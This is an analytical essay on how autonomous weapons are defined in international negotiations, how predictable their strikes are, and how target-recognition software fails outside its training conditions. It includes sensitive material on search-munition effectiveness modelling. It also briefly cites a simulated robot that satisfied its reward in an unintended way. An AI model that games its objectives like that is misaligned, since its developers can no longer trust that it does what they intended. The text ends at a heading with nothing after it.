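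Sari thinks no weapon in service performs the whole series. United Nations investigators reported that Kargu-2 drones used against retreating forces in Libya in 2020 had a "fire, forget and find" capability, but Sari points out that their account does not establish that the drones did any of the earlier checking. At the other extreme, a weapon only strikes a target that people have already selected. Between the two, people choose a category, such as a type of vehicle, and an area to search, and the weapon finds and strikes a member of that category. One weapon is more autonomous than another in choosing targets if people leave more of this narrowing down to it after activation.

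### Why navigation does not count

The ICRC introduced the term "critical functions" in 2014 to separate the automated tasks that raise legal and ethical concerns from the many that do not, such as flight control and self-diagnosis. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) defines autonomous weapons by two critical functions, selecting and attacking targets. "Select" covers searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking targets, and "attack" covers using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying them.

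Navigation is not on the list because it does not determine what the weapon will strike. If an officer sends a cruise missile to a particular building, the missile can fly itself for three hours and the building will still be its only intended target. Although selecting targets is what makes a weapon autonomous, navigation becomes important when the weapon does so, because a munition that can fly itself for three hours may come across many more objects that match its target profile.

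Many weapons automate part of targeting without performing both critical functions. The ICRC cites a study in which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found 154 existing systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Only 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Another 50 recognised targets automatically but left the decision to attack to an operator.

### "Or", "and" and "identify"

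The CCW expert group bases its definition on the same functions but has repeatedly changed the list. Sari traces most of the versions below, and Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) reproduces the July 2024 wording.

| Date | What the system does without human intervention | Effect of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | "identification, selection or engagement" | One function may be enough |
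| July 2024 | "select and engage" | Two functions, both required |
| August 2024 | "identify, select and engage", or support these tasks | Three functions, but systems that only assist could also count |
| November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" | Engagement plus at least one other function |
| May 2025 | "select and engage" | The chair treats identification as part of selection |
| December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage" | All three required; a person may set the target's parameters |
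| June 2026 | "identify, select, and engage" | The same, but with an exclusion for targets that people have determined |

To "engage" a target is to attack it. Under the 2019 wording, a missile that homes in on an aircraft chosen by the pilot might qualify, because it engages the target alone. Requiring all the functions excludes that missile from the definition, along with software that identifies targets but cannot attack them.

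During the first session of 2025, supporters of "and" in the definition cited the group's 2019 report, although its conclusion uses "or". Opponents feared that "and" would create a loophole. For example, a drone might find a lorry, match it to a profile and track it, leaving a soldier two seconds to press a button. If pressing the button counts as selecting the target, the drone falls outside the definition, even though the soldier has added almost nothing.

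Sari takes this concern seriously but does not think "and/or" solves it. If a person does all the selecting, the weapon is just striking a target someone has chosen. He would go back to "select and engage" and read "select" broadly, so that it includes identifying the target and the other steps that lead to the final choice. His proposal would end the argument over which verb covers which step. The soldier with the button would still be a problem, because every version requires the system to act without human intervention. States would have to decide how much a person must do before it counts as intervening.

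"Identify" has caused as much trouble as the connectors. Sari finds at least five meanings of the word in the group's debates. In the weakest sense, a weapon identifies an object when its sensors detect its presence, which almost any sensor-triggered weapon can do. In the legal sense, to identify a target is to classify it as a military objective. If the definition required a weapon to make that judgment, it would probably cover no weapon now in service.

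The meaning that now prevails lies between these two. A weapon identifies a target when it scans its surroundings and matches an object or person to a target profile. The ICRC had earlier treated identification as part of selection, but some states insisted that the two were distinct stages. In September 2025, it proposed restoring "identify" to the text with this meaning, while making clear that a human-written profile does not take a weapon outside the definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December, includes that safeguard as sub-paragraph A (often cited as 1A) but leaves out the explanation of "identify".

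### When people have determined the target

Some delegations still thought the December wording might cover ordinary homing missiles, so the June 2026 version adds a second sentence to sub-paragraph 1A. It excludes a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". A weapon is therefore outside the definition if those people pick out a particular tank, but not if they only set a profile for a type of tank.

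"Group of targets" is harder to interpret. If it could mean "all enemy tanks in this district", the exclusion would remove most of the weapons the definition is meant to cover, since their users always choose a category of target. In the debate of 1 September, Norway understood a group to mean something like "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). Three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would not be a group in this sense, even if the operator had singled out each of them.

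Brazil also noted that an operator might name a specific target without knowing when, where or in what surroundings the weapon would find it. For example, a drone sent after a particular lorry might catch up with it two days later outside a hospital. Brazil did not want the choice of lorry alone to exclude that drone from the definition. It supported a British proposal that people must also determine the circumstances of the engagement.

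Israel replied that the essential question was who determined the target. China objected that operators have used passively activated weapons since the First World War without being able to set the moment of engagement, so a requirement about timing would cover many weapons that China considers non-autonomous. Singapore argued that nobody can determine the exact circumstances of an attack in advance, and suggested that people should only have to take the anticipated circumstances into account. Singapore is right that certainty is impossible, but its wording would let an operator consider very broad possibilities and still have the weapon excluded. Brazil rejected the suggestion for much the same reason.

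On 4 September, the group's chair recorded the delegations' agreed reading of the exclusion. According to a United Nations transcript, a specific group is one that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. If people give the weapon a category and the weapon determines which members to strike, it still falls within the definition. The group adopted its final report by consensus that day, the chair later confirmed at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties.

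The chair also recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The exclusion, however, depends on what people do in a particular attack. The same missile could therefore be outside the definition when its crew aims it at one radar and inside it when they send it to look for any radar. That works reasonably well for rules on use, but for rules on testing or buying weapons, a government would have to consider every way its crews might use the missile.

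### Four weapons under four definitions

This table shows the differences using four examples: a fire-and-forget missile that a crew locks on to a tank before launch, a missile sent at a radar the crew has already located, a munition launched to search an area for any hostile radar, and a mine.

| Weapon | Pentagon directive | ICRC, 2019 | Expert group, 2019 | Expert group, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
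| Fire-and-forget missile at a chosen tank | Semi-autonomous | Not included | Included if engagement alone is enough | Excluded by 1A |
| Missile at a known radar | Semi-autonomous | Not included | Included if engagement alone is enough | Excluded by 1A |
| Munition searching for any hostile radar | Autonomous | Included | Included | Included |
| Mine | Outside the directive | Fits the definition | Fits the wording | Disputed |

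The fire-and-forget missile is the simplest case. Its crew cannot call it back, but they have chosen the tank.

The missile sent at a known radar may find its target only after launch. Scharre and Horowitz explain that crews therefore launch such weapons in a particular direction, with a limited field of view and little time to search, so that only the intended target should be in view when the seeker switches on. If three similar radars were in view, the missile might home in on the wrong one. If the crew widened the search until any of the three was an acceptable target, they would be using the missile much like the search munition. Israel's Harpy, a search munition, compares the signals it detects with a library of hostile ones. Its crew chooses a category of radar but no particular radar, so the Harpy counts as autonomous under all four definitions.

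Mines are the most awkward case. The person who lays a mine does not determine who or what will set it off, so the exclusion in 1A does not apply. Sari would leave mines out because they typically react to a stimulus without applying "discriminating criteria" or choosing between alternatives. But a pressure plate that responds to 150 kilograms and not to 50 does apply a criterion, however crude. A stronger reason to exclude mines is that the CCW already has separate rules for them, as the United States has pointed out. Dividing the work between treaties this way is sensible, but it does not make a mine's selection of victims any less autonomous.

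### The dispute over existing weapons

States that favour a narrower definition are mostly trying to protect weapons they already use and consider lawful. The United States set out its case in a September 2025 working paper, *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which Sari quotes. It described an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can "initiate and execute all actions necessary to engage the target" without an operator. It distinguished missiles that lock on after launch, because the operator who fires one generally intends to strike a particular target and expects the seeker to find it. It concluded that "it makes sense not to include" weapons of this kind.

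A year earlier, in its 2024 submission, the United States had listed the same missiles, along with the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, among weapons that have selected and engaged targets for decades without legal controversy. The two positions are compatible if "select" meant in 2024 that the seeker finds the object and in 2025 that someone or something chooses it. But if one government can use the word in both ways, a treaty that relies on it needs something like sub-paragraph 1A.

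Washington also fears that new restrictions would slow the development of more precise weapons and leave armies using "dumb" ones that endanger more civilians. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz argued that a definition covering many existing weapons was "almost certainly wrong", because the debate was about future ones. Their argument depends on the assumption that autonomous weapons generally did not exist yet, but in the same paper they counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing supervised defensive weapons that could select and engage targets.

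Supporters of a broad definition worry more about weapons that might escape the rules. Stop Killer Robots (2025) urged states to keep the definition broad enough to address the dangers of increasing autonomy. A broad definition would not by itself ban anything, since the expert group's drafts allow states to keep weapons they can use lawfully. It could still require armed forces to adopt extra tests and safeguards for homing missiles that few people object to.

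The June wording excludes those missiles when their crews have determined the target, but it does not exclude all existing weapons. In automatic mode, a ship-defence gun detects, selects and fires at incoming missiles that no crew member has individually chosen, so it appears to meet even the narrower definition.

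## What predictability means: the weapon's behaviour and the force it applies

People can mean several things when they call a weapon unpredictable, and the case for banning unpredictable weapons depends on which one they mean. A mine, for example, works by a rule that anyone can state, but the soldier who lays it can't say what it will hit, whereas the crew of a ship-defence gun usually can say what the gun will hit.

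### A known rule and an unknown victim

Reliability is how often a weapon performs as designed under stated conditions. Predictability of function is how well a person can say what the weapon will do for a given sensor input. Predictability of force is how well the user can say, when activating the weapon, what it will strike, when, where and with what effect. In its 2019 report on human control, the ICRC drew nearly the same distinctions, calling knowledge of how a weapon works "narrow" predictability and knowledge of the outcome "broad" predictability.

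A mine designed to explode whenever more than 10 kilograms presses on it is highly reliable, and its function is completely predictable, if it nearly always does so. But nobody can know who will step on it, or when. Studying the mechanism more closely would not help, because the answer depends on who uses the path where the mine is laid. The ICRC blames this kind of unpredictability for the harm that led to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. It makes the same point about radar-seeking munitions, whose users may also not know whether civilians live next to the radar that the munition finds.

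If damp ruins one fuze in ten, the minefield becomes less reliable, but the rule for when a mine should detonate stays the same. Greater reliability does not necessarily protect civilians, since a mine that always works will also detonate whenever a farmer steps on it. The ICRC's definition obscures this slightly because it describes a reliable weapon as one without failures "or unintended effects". By that wording, a mine that kills a farmer has failed, even if it worked as designed. The ICRC also describes mines as highly reliable, which better fits the narrower meaning of functioning without failure.

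In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) treats predictability and understandability as separate demands: a system should do what people expect, and for reasons they can follow. How far it meets them depends partly on the person, since an engineer may understand software that the soldier using it does not. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) stress in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a later summary of the institute's work, that neither quality is fixed or universally measurable, because both also vary with the surroundings.

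The force a weapon applies can also be easier to predict than its behaviour, which is the reverse of the mine's case. A navy might replace the simple rules in a ship-defence gun with a neural network, a program that learns from examples and whose workings nobody can fully explain. The crew switches the gun on for one minute during a missile attack far out at sea, after confirming that no aircraft or other ships are within range. Nobody can list every radar echo that would make the gun fire, but the crew can predict the force because the only objects the gun can hit are incoming missiles.

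| Weapon and setting | Does it perform as designed? | Can the user state its rule? | Can the user say what it will strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound mine on a footpath | Almost always | Yes | No |
| Mine with a damaged fuze on the same path | Often not | Yes | No |
| Gun with a neural network, nothing else in range | Almost always, if tests at sea went well | No | Yes, apart from which missile |
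| Drone with a neural network over a busy town | Uncertain, if tests took place elsewhere | No | No |

The accuracy of the crew's prediction depends on its information about the surroundings, and an undetected airliner would make the prediction wrong. In a 2019 working paper for the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, the ICRC wrote that all autonomous weapons "will always display a degree of unpredictability" because they interact with their environment. Limiting the environment, area and time in which a weapon operates can reduce that unpredictability.

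### The odds and the single strike

Suppose an armed force launches a munition 100 times in trials and it hits the right kind of vehicle 95 times. Planners can use that figure to decide how many munitions to buy. If they expect 20 launches in a campaign, and the errors are independent, they can also work out that the chance of at least one wrong strike is about 64 per cent. But a commander cannot tell from these figures whether the next strike will be wrong.

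Commanders have never had that kind of certainty. An artillery officer knows only roughly where a shell will land, and the proportionality rule is based on the harm an attacker should expect, which allows for chance. A commander can therefore work with odds, but they must be the odds for the attack in question. The 95 per cent could come from 90 launches in a desert, all correct, and 10 near villages, of which only five were correct. A commander about to launch the munition near a village needs to know the 50 per cent rate for villages, which cannot be worked out from the average alone.

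The commander also needs to know what a wrong strike would hit. An inaccurate shell usually lands near the point the gunner aimed at, so the commander can check what is nearby, but a munition that misidentifies a vehicle may strike anywhere in the search area. A success rate alone does not show how much harm the errors would do, because a strike that wastes a munition on an empty field lowers the rate as much as one that hits a bus and may kill many people.

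Even probabilities are hard to establish for software that recognises images. The ICRC asks what it means for predictability if a self-driving car's software labels something "94% pedestrian", and whether 99.9 per cent would be enough. Testers can't try every possible input, and according to the ICRC they cannot know what share of the possible outputs they have tested. They can use simulations to cover more situations, but must then show that the simulations are accurate.

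### When conditions differ from the tests

A high test score can be a misleading guide to how well recognition software will work in new settings. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) examined software that recognises vehicles in images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and in bad weather. Shaya trained a neural network to tell apart 40 models of civilian vehicle, using images taken on sandstone and bare soil. The network named the right model in 96.8 per cent of other images from those two settings, but in only 22.8 per cent of images from factory, urban and woodland settings. Random guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time.

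The network did poorly partly because it had learned the background. When Shaya repeated the experiment with everything outside a square around the vehicle blanked out, accuracy in the new settings rose to 30.8 per cent. He also erased the middle of every image in an older, widely used collection of images of ten military vehicles, leaving only a thin border of ground. Modern networks score about 99 per cent on the full images. A network trained on the borders alone still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, when guessing would score 10 per cent.

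Accuracy also depended on the viewing angle. Shaya kept the amount of training data constant and varied the angle at which the radar pointed down at the vehicles. Accuracy was between 83 and 89 per cent at the angle used in training. It averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees.

In another experiment, the network was trained on images of 30 of the models at the test angle, but on images of the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. It correctly identified 9 per cent of the test images of those ten and labelled 89.5 per cent as one of the other 30. Shaya describes these as confident misidentifications. However, the network had no "unknown" option, so it had to label every image as one of the models. A designer could add that option, but it would also need testing under changed conditions.

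A commander who had seen only the software's score of 96.8 per cent on familiar ground would have been badly misinformed about its performance elsewhere, where it scored 22.8 per cent. These figures are not estimates of how often a weapon would hit the wrong thing, because naming one of 40 civilian models is harder than telling a tank from a lorry, and an arms manufacturer would presumably train its software on more than two kinds of ground.

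Specialised training on radar images did not solve the problem. Shaya tested a network that its developers had first trained on about 180,000 such images, and it scored 16.8 per cent in the new settings. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the collection of civilian vehicles, had already reported that no single method worked under all the changes in imaging conditions.

Ordinary camera images present similar difficulties. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, who work for European defence companies and research institutes, tested eight families of detection software on military footage from France and Norway. The footage was not public, so no developer could have trained on it. Its 3,316 frames showed people, cars and armoured vehicles, some in snow or partly hidden by trees. The software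 had been trained on civilian images and only had to find people and vehicles, not tell tanks from cars.

The researchers measured average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a program misses objects or marks things that are not there. The best result was 29.3. For small objects seen from the air, no program exceeded 10 on a stricter version of the measure. Further training on civilian drone footage raised one leading program's score on aerial images from 18.7 to 25.8 but lowered its score on images taken from the ground from 29.7 to 21.9.

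Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. Their results make this plausible but don't prove it, because they did not train any of the programs on military images for comparison. They also gave no score on civilian images, so we can't tell how far performance dropped on military ones. Some of the low scores reflect a strict measure, which penalised programs for drawing a box around a tank that left out the gun barrel.

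Target recognition systems have long tended to lose accuracy when conditions differ from those in their training data. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of earlier work, covered methods trained to recognise three military vehicles at a viewing angle of 17 degrees. Their average accuracy was 98.15 per cent at 30 degrees and 76.32 per cent at 45 degrees. Vehicle detection in infrared drone footage has the same difficulty when the weather, altitude or place changes, according to *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026). Long experience on real roads has not eliminated such errors in self-driving cars. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, lists missed detections as one of four general types of crash involving these cars in San Francisco.

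Some failures of autonomous systems can be foreseen, although Holland Michel's 2021 UNIDIR report on data problems describes the ways they fail as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". The radar's viewing angle, for example, is always known, so Shaya suggests referring an image to a human analyst whenever the software has learned a possible match only from very different angles. An activated autonomous weapon has no analyst to check the image, but its designer could make it hold fire in the same circumstances. Such a rule works for changes that designers have thought of and can measure, but it is much harder to write one for an unfamiliar street.

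### Software that learns

With rule-based software, an engineer can read the instructions and work out what a given input will produce. The ICRC says most existing autonomous weapons work this way. An air-defence system, for example, may fire at anything travelling within a certain speed range and on a certain path. With a trained neural network, engineers can test any image they have and will normally get the same answer each time, but they can't list every image the network would identify as a target. The network is unpredictable mainly because people don't know what it has learned, and any randomness in its behaviour is a lesser cause.

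Training can also produce behaviour that satisfies the developers' instructions in a way they did not expect. The ICRC describes a simulated six-legged robot whose developers rewarded it for walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground. It ended up on its back, walking on its elbows. The developers could see this immediately, but it is harder to see that a target recogniser is relying on the ground around a tank. Such a recogniser may pass every test until someone uses it on different ground.

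For this reason, Article 36 argues that people can't predict a system they don't understand well enough. Shaya's experiments support this, but they also show that a partial understanding can be useful. He never explained how the network reached any single answer, but by erasing the vehicles he showed that the background alone could produce most of a high score. That is enough to warn a user against trusting the score elsewhere.

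In most civilian applications, developers stop training the software before they release it, because learning during use leads to more errors. The ICRC cites a Microsoft chatbot that kept learning from the public and soon began expressing extremist views. If a weapon kept learning after activation, this would undermine both its test results and its legal review, because both would apply to an earlier version of the program. Users could still predict the weapon's behaviour if designers put firm limits on what the learning could change, but without such limits they would have little to base their predictions on.

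### Swarms

A swarm is a group of weapons that respond to one another as well as to their surroundings. Ten drones have 45 pairs that might interact, and 100 drones have 4,950. Suppose each drone searches near any drone that has found a match. If one drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, others will gather over the farm and examine everything there, which gives them more chances to make the same mistake. The designers could have tested each drone thoroughly on its own without finding this problem.

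Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions of this kind can create feedback loops, and think they may be more likely in systems that use machine learning. The ICRC argues that people can predict a complex swarm's behaviour only through probability distributions, which estimate how likely each outcome is. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects on that basis, and concludes that such swarms would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

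Relying on probability can't by itself be the problem, since an artillery officer does so too. But the officer has a well-tested estimate, and nearly all the shells fall within a small area. The ICRC's doubt is justified for a swarm if its range of behaviour is unmeasured or wide enough to include striking the farm, but not for every group of weapons that exchange data. The ICRC also limits its conclusion to swarms based on machine learning, although simple fixed rules can just as well make a swarm gather over the farm.

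### An enemy who looks for mistakes

Besides these unintended sources of error, an enemy in war will try to cause mistakes. The ICRC cites research from 2018 in which a few small stickers on a stop sign made image-recognition software read it as a speed-limit sign. The ICRC expects armed forces to face such attempts constantly. In its later position paper, it adds hacking and false signals, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

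Deliberate deception affects the odds of error differently from bad weather because an enemy can learn what causes an error and reproduce it. If software misreads one image in a hundred during tests, a user might expect about the same rate in similar conditions. But if the enemy discovers what caused that one misreading and can reproduce it, the error rate for the objects that matter most could approach 100 per cent, and the test results, though accurate, would not help the user predict this.

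An enemy would usually try to make the weapon miss, for instance by disguising a tank as something else. This wastes the attack but need not endanger civilians. The danger is greater if the enemy uses decoys or false signals that draw strikes towards places where civilians live. A user may notice this pattern in time if they can cancel strikes, but will learn of it only afterwards if nobody can recall the munition.

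### Is an unpredictable weapon indiscriminate by nature?

Customary law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Lawyers judge this by the weapon's normal or expected circumstances of use, before considering any particular attack.

The ICRC argues that some autonomous weapons fail this test because their software prevents users from understanding, predicting or explaining the weapon's output. It says these users cannot direct the weapon at a specific military objective and have no real control over its effects, so using it would be "tantamount to blind firing". The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

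The argument moves from the weapon's output to its effects, in other words from function to force, but being able to explain the output is different from being able to limit the effects. Nobody can explain the output of the imaginary ship-defence gun, but its crew can direct it at missiles and limit its effects by choosing when and where to switch it on. If the navy expects to use the gun only in this way, it is hard to see why the gun would be indiscriminate by nature. The mine's output is as easy to explain as any weapon's, but that does not protect people who step on it.

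The ICRC's wording leaves some room for this. Its proposal includes the word "sufficiently", and the summary of its position paper says only that opacity "potentially" makes a weapon indiscriminate. The claim is strongest for a weapon meant for general use in varied places, because its users would have to rely on the software to tell lawful targets from everything else. If they could not foresee how the software would do that, they would have no other way to direct the weapon.

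### Reliable software and fallible soldiers

One objection is that software can be opaque and still work. William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, considers it in *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), written for the Lieber Institute, a centre on the law of war at the US military academy at West Point. He asks whether good test results are enough when nobody knows how the software produced them, since it may have got the right results for the wrong reasons and could later fail disastrously.

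Shaya's experiment with erased vehicles shows that this happens, but not that an explanation is the only remedy. An armed force could test the software in many more settings, run similar experiments to find out what it relies on, and then use the weapon only in conditions close to those of the tests. With enough of this work, a user might have good grounds for predicting what the system will do, even without an explanation. Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to require more of it where mistakes would be more serious.

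It is hard to know when a weapon has been tested enough. Boothby says testers must list every factor that can make a system go wrong and test for all of them. If Holland Michel is even partly right about unforeseeable failures, testers cannot complete that list for a complex weapon in a complex place. They would have a better chance if the armed force narrowed the conditions of use, so the reliability objection works best for weapons with narrow uses.

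The other objection is that human fighters are unpredictable too. They panic, misread gestures and sometimes disobey orders, and nobody can inspect their brains to find out why. Boothby accepts that people make mistakes, perhaps more as warfare speeds up, but argues that others can identify, understand and learn from a person's errors, which may not be possible with AI, or not quickly enough.

That answer is only partly convincing. People often explain their own mistakes poorly, whereas investigators can rerun a program on recorded sensor data to see whether it repeats the error. Article 36 wants the law to require "explicability", partly so that courts and victims can get an account of what went wrong. This is a good reason to want explanations, but it concerns what happens after a strike and does not show that the user could not direct the weapon beforehand.

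Soldiers and software fail in different ways. Two soldiers who see the same tractor may disagree about what it is, and one may stop the other from firing, whereas a thousand munitions with identical software are likely to make the same mistake about it. A soldier can also refuse to fire at the last moment. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon that cannot be recalled, the only judgment about the target is the one people made in advance, so poor predictions matter more than they do with troops. But if opaque software made fewer mistakes than soldiers under the same conditions, and its users knew what those conditions were, calling it indiscriminate by nature would be hard to defend.

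## How area, time and number of strikes affect what can be predicted

The user of a weapon already in service can do little about its sensors or software, but can often decide how large an area it searches and for how long. Suppose one munition searches a single field for ten seconds and an identical one searches a whole district for two hours. Both would react to a given tractor in the same way, but the second is far more likely to come across one.

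### Wider searches and older information

In his paper for Article 36, Moyes argues that a user's assumptions are more likely to fail if the information behind them is old, the area is wide, the search is long or the surroundings are complex. The danger also increases with the number of strikes and how destructive they are.

The size of the search area matters because the user has to know what is in it. Suppose every two square kilometres of countryside contain, on average, one civilian vehicle that the weapon could mistake for a target. An area of 10 square kilometres would contain about five such vehicles, and a scout with a small drone might find them all and see where they are heading. An area of 100 square kilometres would contain about 50, and by the time the scout found the last one, the first would probably have moved.

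The only area that matters for prediction is the ground the weapon searches. A missile might fly 80 kilometres with its seeker off and search only the last kilometre, so Moyes distinguishes a weapon's range from the area over which it can sense and strike.

A moving weapon usually covers more area the longer it operates. A munition that scans a strip 500 metres wide while flying at 120 kilometres an hour covers one square kilometre a minute, or 100 in an hour and forty minutes. A mine stays in place, but more people and vehicles are likely to reach it the longer it remains active. If tractors cross the spot at random, once every 100 days on average, the chance that one sets off the mine is about 10 per cent in the first ten days and 63 per cent in the first 100.

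The user's information also becomes less reliable over time. If a drone photographs a valley at 6:00, a commander activates a munition at 8:00 and it strikes at 9:40, the photograph is three hours and forty minutes old when the munition strikes. The ICRC told the CCW expert group in 2019 that legal assessments must be "reasonably proximate in time" to the strike. It gave no time limit, and no single limit would suit every case. A photograph of an anchored warship may remain accurate for hours, while one of a road during an evacuation may be useless after five minutes. The ICRC's later position paper adds that changes become larger and more likely as the area, the duration and the pace of events increase.

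Even when a weapon will search only one field, the user can't say what it will hit there if nobody has looked at the field. Moyes accepts this, and describes limits on area and time as ways to make it possible for people to know enough.

### More strikes and bigger warheads

A false trigger uses up a weapon that can strike only once, but if the weapon can strike again, the same cause may trigger another mistaken strike elsewhere.

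A larger warhead makes the effects harder to predict even if the weapon strikes the right thing, because the user doesn't know where the strike will happen. If 200 people per square kilometre are out in the open, a small warhead that endangers anyone within 10 metres will have an average of 0.06 bystanders in range. A warhead that endangers anyone within 50 metres covers 25 times the area, which raises the average to about 1.6. The average is a poor guide to any one strike, since people gather at bus stops and markets. The user of the larger warhead needs to know who might be near each vehicle that might match the target profile, whereas the user of the smaller one mainly needs to know which vehicles might match.

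The United Kingdom argued in 2019 that new technology could reduce harm in towns by allowing smaller and more precise warheads. Moyes replies that this may be true, but that states have set no clear upper limit on the explosive force of sensor-triggered weapons, in towns or anywhere else.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple model can show how these factors combine. All the numbers in it are invented.

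Suppose a weapon searches an area of A square kilometres. The area contains intended targets and look-alikes, which are civilian objects that might match the target profile. Both are scattered at random, with average densities of t targets and c look-alikes per square kilometre. The weapon matches each target it passes to the profile with probability p and each look-alike with probability q, and it strikes every object it matches.

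The weapon therefore meets look-alikes that match at an average rate of qc per square kilometre, and targets that match at a rate of pt. With random scattering, the chance of meeting no matching look-alike in the whole area is exp(−qcA), where exp(x) means the number 2.718 raised to the power x. If the weapon can strike as often as it likes, the chance that it hits at least one look-alike is:

1 − exp(−qcA)

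A single-shot weapon strikes the first thing that matches. That object is a look-alike with probability qc/(qc + pt), and the chance that the weapon finds any match at all is 1 − exp(−(qc + pt)A). Multiplying the two gives the chance that its one strike hits a look-alike:

(qc/(qc + pt)) × (1 − exp(−(qc + pt)A))

Let t be 0.05, c be 0.5 and p be 0.8, so that there are ten look-alikes for every target and the weapon recognises four targets in five. Testers report that q is 0.02, so the weapon misidentifies one look-alike in 50 as a target. The table also gives the results if the testers were wrong and q is really 0.10.

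| Chance of hitting a look-alike | 10 square km | 100 square km |
|---|---|---|
| Single shot, q = 0.02 | 8% | 20% |
| Unlimited strikes, q = 0.02 | 10% | 63% |
| Single shot, q = 0.10 | 33% | 56% |
| Unlimited strikes, q = 0.10 | 39% | 99% |

The number of strikes allowed matters a great deal in the large search but hardly at all in the small one, where the weapon will seldom find more than one match. If q is 0.02, the chance of hitting a look-alike over 100 square kilometres is 35 per cent with at most two strikes and 59 per cent with at most five. A limit of five does little to reduce this risk, because the weapon would find only about five matches anyway.

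Widening the search area raises the single-shot weapon's chance of hitting a look-alike from 8 to 20 per cent, where it levels off, and its chance of hitting a target from 31 to 79 per cent. One strike in five hits a look-alike whatever the size of the area, because the mix of targets and look-alikes is the same everywhere. A smaller area therefore makes a strike less likely, but doesn't make any strike that occurs more likely to hit a target. In this model, the best reason to limit the area of a single-shot weapon is that people can find out more about a small area.

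If q were five times the testers' estimate, a commander who relied on that estimate would expect an 8 per cent risk in the small search when the true risk was 33 per cent. An error of that size is plausible given how much worse Shaya's vehicle-recognition network did on unfamiliar ground, although identifying vehicle models is a different task.

Outdated information about the area can make the predictions just as wrong, even when the tests were right. The formulas use q and c only as a product, so if families fleeing the fighting raise the density of look-alikes, c, from 0.5 to 2.5, the results are those in the table for q = 0.10. If instead the civilians stay and four-fifths of the targets leave, the single-shot weapon's chance of hitting a look-alike in the large search rises from 20 to 46 per cent, because there are fewer targets for it to hit first.

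These percentages measure danger, which is not quite the same as unpredictability. With q at 0.10, unlimited strikes and 100 square kilometres, a well-informed user could predict with 99 per cent confidence that the weapon would hit something it shouldn't. The user still could not predict which of about 50 look-alikes it would hit, or where or when.

### Air force models of searching munitions

Military engineers have used much the same mathematics to design such weapons. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) calculates how likely a munition is to find a real target before it is used up on a false one. Jacques, a US Air Force officer, reports that earlier analyses found the rate of false attacks per square kilometre to be the most critical factor in whether these munitions succeed. The rate depends on the weapon and where it is used.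 Jacques expects far fewer false attacks from a munition looking for a Scud missile launcher in a desert than from one looking for a command van around a motorway junction.

Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, derived the single-shot formula above for one of their scenarios. They also modelled the trade-off between p and q, since a less strict sensor recognises more targets but accepts more false ones. Their example has an average of five targets and 50 false targets in the search area, like the larger search above, but planners can choose how strict the sensor is. The setting that gave the best chance of hitting a target, 79 per cent, also gave a 16 per cent chance of hitting a false one. Holding that risk to 10 per cent required a sensor so strict that it recognised only 29 per cent of the targets it passed.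 The chance of hitting a target fell only to 71 per cent, because the munition had several opportunities to find one.

Another of their scenarios gives a stronger reason to limit the area. The munition searches for a single target by spiralling outwards from its estimated position. False targets are equally common everywhere, but the real one is probably near the centre, so the further out the munition finds an object, the less likely that object is to be the real target. With a search radius ten times the typical error in the target's reported position, the best fixed setting gave a 61.5 per cent chance of hitting the target and a 38.5 per cent chance of hitting something else. According to their formulas, stopping at a fifth of that radius with the same setting would reduce the risk of a wrong strike to about 25 per cent, while the chance of hitting the target would fall only to about 57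 per cent.

Kish and colleagues also let the sensor's strictness vary during the flight. The lower they set the permitted risk of a false attack, the earlier the sensor was switched off under the best plan. When they capped the risk at 20 per cent but made the munition search the full circle at one fixed setting, its chance of hitting the target fell to 5.7 per cent. A limit on area can therefore help the attacker as well as protect bystanders, if the attacker knows roughly where the target is.

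The engineers were optimistic about what users would know. Kish and colleagues state that planners can obtain all the relevant figures from the sensor's specification and from intelligence on the enemy's forces. *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (Rosario, 2007), a thesis from the same air force institute, likewise relies on "readily available battlespace intelligence" for the density of false targets. Intelligence on enemy forces may include the number of decoys or old tanks in a valley, but it would not normally include the number of tractors and school buses.

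### What the model leaves out

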